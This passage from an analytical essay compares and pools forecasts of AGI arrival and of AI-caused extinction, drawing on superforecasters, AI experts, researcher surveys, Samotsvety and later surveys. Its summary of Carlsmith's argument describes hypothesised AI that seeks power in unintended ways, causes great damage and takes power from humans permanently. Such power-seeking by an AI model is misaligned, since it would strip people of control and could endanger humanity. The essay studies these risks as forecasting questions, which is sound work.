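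Using the superforecasters' forecast instead of the crowd's delays the date by about 24 years, the largest effect of any choice about whose forecasts to use. But dedicated forecasters disagree with each other. The 2023 median from Samotsvety, whose members are also dedicated, was 11 years earlier than the superforecasters' estimated date. Some of the most dedicated AI forecasters are regular Metaculus users, so the crowd's early date doesn't reflect only casual users' views.

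The definition can move the date further than any of these choices. The same population of researchers, answering in the same month, gave dates for tasks and for occupations that were 69 years apart. Pooling reduces the effect because the definition affects only one of the three groups, but the equal-weight median still moves by about nine years.

| Choice | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations, researchers only | 69 years |
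| Crowd or superforecasters | about 24 years |
| Naming years or naming probabilities (HLMI) | 17 years |
| Counting the chance that AGI never comes (LEAP experts) | about 7 years |
| One vote per group or one per person | about 5 years |
| Averaging probabilities or taking medians (researchers, HLMI) | 3 to 6 years |
| Epoch AI's weights or equal weights | about 2 years |

An analyst with limited time should therefore settle the definition and the question format before refining the forecasters' weights. The comparison between the crowd and superforecasters would be more informative if both had answered the same question in the same month. LEAP could arrange this by asking its panel the Metaculus question word for word. Any remaining gap would come from the forecasters and the pooling, and analysts could then start to ask whether dedicated forecasters know something that casual ones don't.

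## How the choices move AI risk estimates

The choices in the last section moved the forecast date of AGI by years or decades. Similar choices can change an estimate of extinction risk by a factor of ten or more. Most forecast dates fall within about a century of one another, so any average of them lands in that range. Most risk estimates are close to zero and a few are very high, so they span several powers of ten. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists earlier estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI that run from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000.

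Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed even more. One reader who analyzed the raw data found that estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

A few high forecasts can dominate the mean, and a few near zero can dominate the geometric mean of odds (see the section on pooling rules). In the tournament's first round, one superforecaster gave AI a 21.9% chance of causing extinction by 2030. Among 88 superforecasters, that answer alone adds about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, which is about 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%.

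The tournament's organizers mostly reported medians, which avoid both problems within a group, but anyone who wants a single number still has to combine the groups.

### Combining superforecasters and experts

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The table combines the two medians in several ways.

| Method | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
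|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic mean, 9 to 1 for superforecasters | 0.64% |
| Arithmetic mean, 9 to 1 for experts | 2.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, then an exponent of 2 | 0.01% |

Weighting all 88 superforecasters and 29 experts equally gives a mean of 1.0%. Without extremizing, the results differ by a factor of about four. Extremizing with an exponent of 2 divides the pooled risk by 90, to about 1 in 8,500, which is about 30 times lower than the superforecasters' median. There are good reasons not to extremize here.

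The tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams, so they shared much of their evidence, which leaves little for extremizing to correct. The two groups also disagreed about what the evidence meant, and combining their forecasts doesn't resolve that disagreement.

The result also depends on the starting point, which is only a guess here. With a starting point of one in a thousand instead of 50%, the same exponent would raise the pooled risk to about 10%. Leaving the pooled estimate unadjusted is the better choice.

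### Weighting by short-run accuracy

We can use the tournament to compare several ways of weighting the same forecasters. Weighting them by short-run accuracy would leave the pooled estimate roughly unchanged, as explained in the section on track records.

The published analysis of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests why. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so questions about the next two years had little chance of separating them from the unworried. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

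### Weighting by skill at predicting other people

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately earned the highest scores. Hadshar compares the best fifth of each group with the whole group.

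| Forecast for 2100 | All superforecasters | Best 16 at predicting others | All experts | Best 5 at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Counting only the best predictors lowers the geometric mean of odds for extinction from 1.1% to about 0.15%, a larger change than any other weighting in the tournament produced.

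The argument for giving more weight to people who predict others' views well is that they probably understand the arguments on both sides. Some evidence suggests that they are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it partly rewards people for having typical views. Suppose Wendy thinks the risk is 0.5% and Xavier thinks it is 10%. Each guesses that the median superforecaster's estimate is halfway between their own and the true median of 0.38%. Wendy guesses 0.44% and Xavier guesses 5.2%, so Wendy scores far better. Both made the same mistake about other people, and their scores are no evidence of who is right about AI.

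Something like this probably happened. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know one another's opinions, because they are a small community that has discussed forecasts for years. The expert figure also comes from only five people, so 0.15% is more useful as a test of how low a defensible pooled estimate can go than as a best estimate.

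### Weighting by expertise

Giving more weight to AI experts than to superforecasters raises the risk estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares its results with the tournament's and reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. The experts' interval is wide because there were so few of them. The median estimate of AI risk was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general.

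Specialists in pathogens and nuclear weapons, who had no special knowledge of AI, estimated its risk at about five times the superforecasters' figure. Knowing how AI works is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. People who work on one kind of catastrophe may take all kinds more seriously. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

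The experts had also selected themselves. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement argued that experts who agreed to months of debate about the end of the world, and then stayed, were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

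Thousands of ordinary AI researchers also gave much higher figures than superforecasters, which self-selection can't easily explain. The researchers' median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though that event is broader than extinction.

The strongest argument for giving experts more weight is that they were less wrong about AI benchmarks. The weight of about 74% for experts, derived from those results in the section on track records, gives a mean risk of 2.3%. However, using that weight assumes that people who predict AI progress well also predict its consequences well. The tournament's follow-up survey can be used to partly check this, because it asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070.

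| Chance that humans go extinct | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier medians because not everyone answered the follow-up survey. When both groups assume the same AGI date, the gap between them falls from a factor of nine to six, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives. Extending the horizon to 2200 reduces the gap to a factor of about two. Many superforecasters may accept that AGI could lead to extinction but expect extinction to take longer.

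These answers also let us estimate how much faster AI progress should change the superforecasters' figure. In 2022 they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, which accounts for 0.13 points of their 0.225% risk. The remaining 0.095 points come from the 87% chance of no AGI by then, a risk of about 0.11% in that case. If they now put AGI by 2070 at 60%, their overall risk would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%. That is nearly three times their original answer and still well below the experts'. (The calculation is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

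### What participants had seen and when they answered

The tournament's background material included earlier estimates of AI risk. One commenter counted seven, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' 3% estimate might therefore reflect these earlier estimates more than their own analysis. But superforecasters saw the same list and answered 0.38%, so the list explains the gap between the groups only if experts were much easier to influence.

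The format of a question can change people's answers about tiny risks. In a separate survey of college graduates, the organizers asked some people for percentages, and gave others examples of unlikely events and asked them for odds. The median answers were 5% and about 1 in 15 million, nearly a millionfold difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. No one has tested that, and even an effect a thousand times smaller could change a pooled estimate by more than the choice between a mean and a geometric mean.

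Scott Alexander discusses other objections in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, saw nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. He thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly and that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. Alexander is less worried about incentives because, although nobody can collect a prize after extinction, most of the prize money rewarded good arguments, forecasts of nearer events and predictions of other people's answers.

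Timing may matter more, because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT launched. Alexander notes that Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. Multiplying the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by the same factor would raise it from 0.38% to about 1%. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their original answers.

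### The median and mean of AI researchers

Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers had three versions of its extinction question, and each person received one. All three were about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | People who answered | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 47% |
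| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The median answer was 10% for the question about extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for the other two questions. More people also gave a probability of at least 10% for losing control than for AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the median should have been the same or lower, but the vivid description of the cause apparently doubled it.

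The mean is much higher than the median. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, a wiki page that collects such estimates, gives the survey's mean as 14.4% and its median as 5%, figures that match the question about the next 100 years. We can work out roughly who makes the difference:

- Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean.
- About 9% answered between 5% and 10%, so they contribute at most 0.9 points.
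- The other 41% must contribute the remaining 11 points, which means that their average answer was at least 27%.

More than three quarters of the mean comes from the 41% who gave at least 10%, and the median barely reflects how high their answers were. On another question in the survey, about "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, because the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

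Giving more weight to researchers who had thought more about the question would raise the combined risk estimate. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little, though they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

### Samotsvety, Metaculus and Carlsmith's report

Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want, would take over by 2100. Eleven members gave estimates ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine. Trimming made little difference, since including all eleven gives about 27%.

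The choice of members mattered more. Five of the eleven had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and their pooled estimate was 14%. The other six must therefore have averaged roughly 40%. Background was associated with a large difference in estimated risk, even among forecasters who had strong records and had discussed the same material.

At the time, Metaculus put extinction from AI at about 2 to 2.5%, which made Samotsvety's 25% look ten times higher. Part of the gap arises because Samotsvety estimated the risk of an AI takeover, which people could survive. One AI safety researcher guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would end in human extinction. If so, Samotsvety's estimate implies an extinction risk of about 6%, about three times the Metaculus figure. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe happens before advanced AI arrives, which raises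 its estimate slightly. Metaculus users have a small incentive to answer too low, because they would not lose points for a low forecast if extinction happened.

The wording also changes any pooled estimate that includes Samotsvety. The mean of 0.38%, 3% and 25% is 9.5%, but replacing the 25% with 6% lowers it to 3.1%. Analysts should convert estimates so that they refer to the same event before choosing weights, even if the conversion is rough.

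Most of Samotsvety's members had read Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI that seeks power, or at least skimmed it. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of several steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and understands how to gain power (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive (40%).
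4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).

The product is about 14%. The remaining steps, in which the damage grows into a permanent loss of human power, reduce it to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Samotsvety members, a few of them superforecasters, reviewed Carlsmith's report section by section in weekly meetings. The member who published the group's forecasts had expected a lot of skepticism, but almost all members seemed to give at least a 5% chance of humans losing power by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. The tournament's superforecasters had Carlsmith's estimate in their background material, yet their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Samotsvety may have taken the argument more seriously because it spent more time on it, or because it had recruited some members through social connections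 with people who already worried about AI. We can't separate these explanations without paying randomly chosen superforecasters to study the report.

When a risk estimate multiplies several steps, the result depends on whether the analyst pools forecasts before or after multiplying. Suppose Yara gives each of two steps 90% and Zoe gives each 10%. Yara's product is 81% and Zoe's is 1%, so the mean of their products is 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for both steps and a product of only 25%. The analyst should multiply each person's answers before pooling them, as with LEAP's two AGI questions in the last section. Long chains also tend to give small numbers. Someone who never goes above 80% on any step can't get more than about 26% from six steps.

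### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not closed the gap between superforecasters and people who specialize in AI. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight experts on AI forecasting about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within one year, or a higher risk of disasters as bad as COVID-19. The superforecasters' median forecasts were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%.

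The two groups agreed much more closely about AI itself. The median expert gave a 20.5% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. The groups' forecasts of the extreme events still differed when they assumed this acceleration. As in the 2022 tournament, they disagreed mainly about the effects of powerful AI on the world.

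METR warns that some of its combined figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. With only 18 people, one more participant on either side could noticeably shift a combined estimate. The pooling method also matters when forecasts are far apart. For example, the arithmetic mean of 0.5% and 18% is 9.3%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Because the attendees already work on these risks, the figures describe that community's views, not those of experts in general.

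| Group | Event | Median or pooled estimate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | about 2% | |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | |
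| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The groups with higher estimates mostly answered questions about broader events and tended to have a stronger prior interest in AI risk. Reweighting the published medians cannot separate these two influences. A study could do so by asking every group the same questions, with separate ones for extinction, takeover and disempowerment.

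### When to publish the spread

Reporting a single number is reasonable when forecasters answered the same question and most of their estimates are within a factor of two or three of one another. Estimates of AI risk rarely meet either condition. A pooled figure of 1.7% is more than four times the typical superforecaster's answer and just over half the typical expert's, so it does not reflect a moderate consensus, even though it may look like one.

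A more useful report would give the exact event, each group's median, mean and quartiles, and the shares of people who gave estimates above 1% and above 10%. It should also state how many people answered zero and how the analyst handled those answers. Confidence intervals around medians are a poor substitute. The superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75% describes how much their median might change if the organizers had recruited other superforecasters. It is much narrower than the range of their opinions, and it doesn't measure how unsure each person is.

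Asking forecasters for both parts and totals can also show how rough their answers are. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, and the total may include causes missing from the list, but the answers are too rough for the second digit of the 0.38% median for AI to be meaningful.

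### Using the estimates in a decision

People can agree on how to allocate resources while disagreeing about the risk. Tournament participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among several catastrophic risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of eight.

Whether the choice of weights matters depends on what the decision costs. Suppose a program would cut the risk of extinction from AI by one hundredth, for example from 1% to 0.99%. With 8 billion people alive, each risk estimate implies an average number of lives the program would save. The table ignores future generations and the delay before any lives are saved.

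| Estimated risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life, $50 billion program | Cost per life, $2 trillion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (extremized) | 8,000 | $6.3 million | $250 million |
| 0.15% (best at predicting others) | 120,000 | $420,000 | $17 million |
| 0.64% (9 to 1 for superforecasters) | 510,000 | $98,000 | $3.9 million |
| 2.7% (9 to 1 for experts) | 2.2 million | $23,000 | $930,000 |

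If a government will pay up to $10 million to save a life, the $50 billion program is worthwhile at every estimate, so the government doesn't need to settle the weights. The $2 trillion program is worthwhile under either set of 9-to-1 weights, but not if only the forecasters who best predict other people's forecasts count. Reciprocal scoring is therefore worth debating only for the larger program.

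The mean suits an expected-loss calculation because expected loss is proportional to the probability. But if the mean depends on a few high answers, analysts should check it first. Some tournament participants reported seeing careless entries, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. Analysts should remove self-contradictory answers, whether high or low, and then recalculate the mean without the highest remaining answer. If it falls sharply, they should read that person's reasons or ask for them. Dropping the answer just because it is high amounts to assuming that the person is certainly wrong.

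In the survey of AI researchers, 41% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so removing one person would change little. Decision makers can instead ask how much they trust this group. Its average answer was at least 27%, so even if everyone else put the risk at zero, the pooled estimate would be above 1% unless the group got less than about 4% of the weight.
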